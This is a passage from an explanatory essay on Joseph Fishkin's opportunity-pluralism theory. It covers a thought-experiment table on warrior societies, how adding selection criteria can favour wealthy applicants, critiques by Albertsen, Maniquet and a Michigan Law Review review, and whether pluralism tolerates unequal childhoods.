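|---|---|---|---|
| One calling | 60% | 4.4% | 400 |
| Five, upbringing helps in all | 99% | 20% | 1,830 |
| Five, upbringing helps only in fighting | 74% | 37% | 3,360 |

When upbringing helps everywhere, more than four times as many non-warriors' children find a good place, yet the gap between the groups grows from about 56 percentage points to 79. Pluralism makes the society much better to live in but, measured by that gap, less equal. Both measures improve only if the new paths reward things that warrior parents cannot easily provide. In real societies, money and confident, well-spoken parents probably help on most paths, which would put those societies closer to the middle row.

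Adding criteria can make opportunities less equal. Ivy-Plus colleges consider many qualities besides test scores, and the richest applicants gain from it. The Notre Dame reviewer points out that a bottleneck with clear criteria can limit the influence of connections and discrimination. A single examination is a severe bottleneck, but a poor child can at least find out what it requires. Many separate selectors also reward people who know how to apply to all of them. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), a mathematical model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, finds that differences in how many applications people send matter less under a shared algorithm than under independent ones. Someone who can send only three applications loses less when every employer would have made the same decision.

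Joseph Fishkin could answer that a path only the rich can find is not really open, so the society has more work to do on that bottleneck. This reply is reasonable, but it brings back the comparison between rich and poor children that his theory was meant to avoid. Albertsen is not convinced that pluralism improves on equal opportunity, since an egalitarian could also want everyone to have many opportunities that they value. He also asks what the theory implies about people who waste good chances, and how large the rewards of each position should be. The economist François Maniquet (2017), in *Opportunities, Welfare, and Social Justice*, finds more that is new in the theory and identifies two aspects of it that conflict deeply with economists' accounts of equal opportunity. *The Disability–Employability Divide*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, criticises Fishkin's book for leaving disability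 largely unexplored and uses its theory to examine how disability law creates its own bottlenecks.

Pluralism might also leave childhoods unequal. Joseph Fishkin's theory treats early learning as a developmental bottleneck, and he wants schools to show children possibilities that their parents never mentioned. He also told The Inequality Podcast that inequality of wealth or income will always produce some inequality of opportunity, because part of what money buys is "opportunities for oneself, for one's children". But once every child can reach a reasonable range of good lives, his theory gives much less reason to object if some children can reach far more. That would satisfy a reformer who wanted every child to have a decent chance, but one who wanted children of equal talent to have equal prospects would still have to argue about food, schools and tutors, and about how much parents may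 do for their children.
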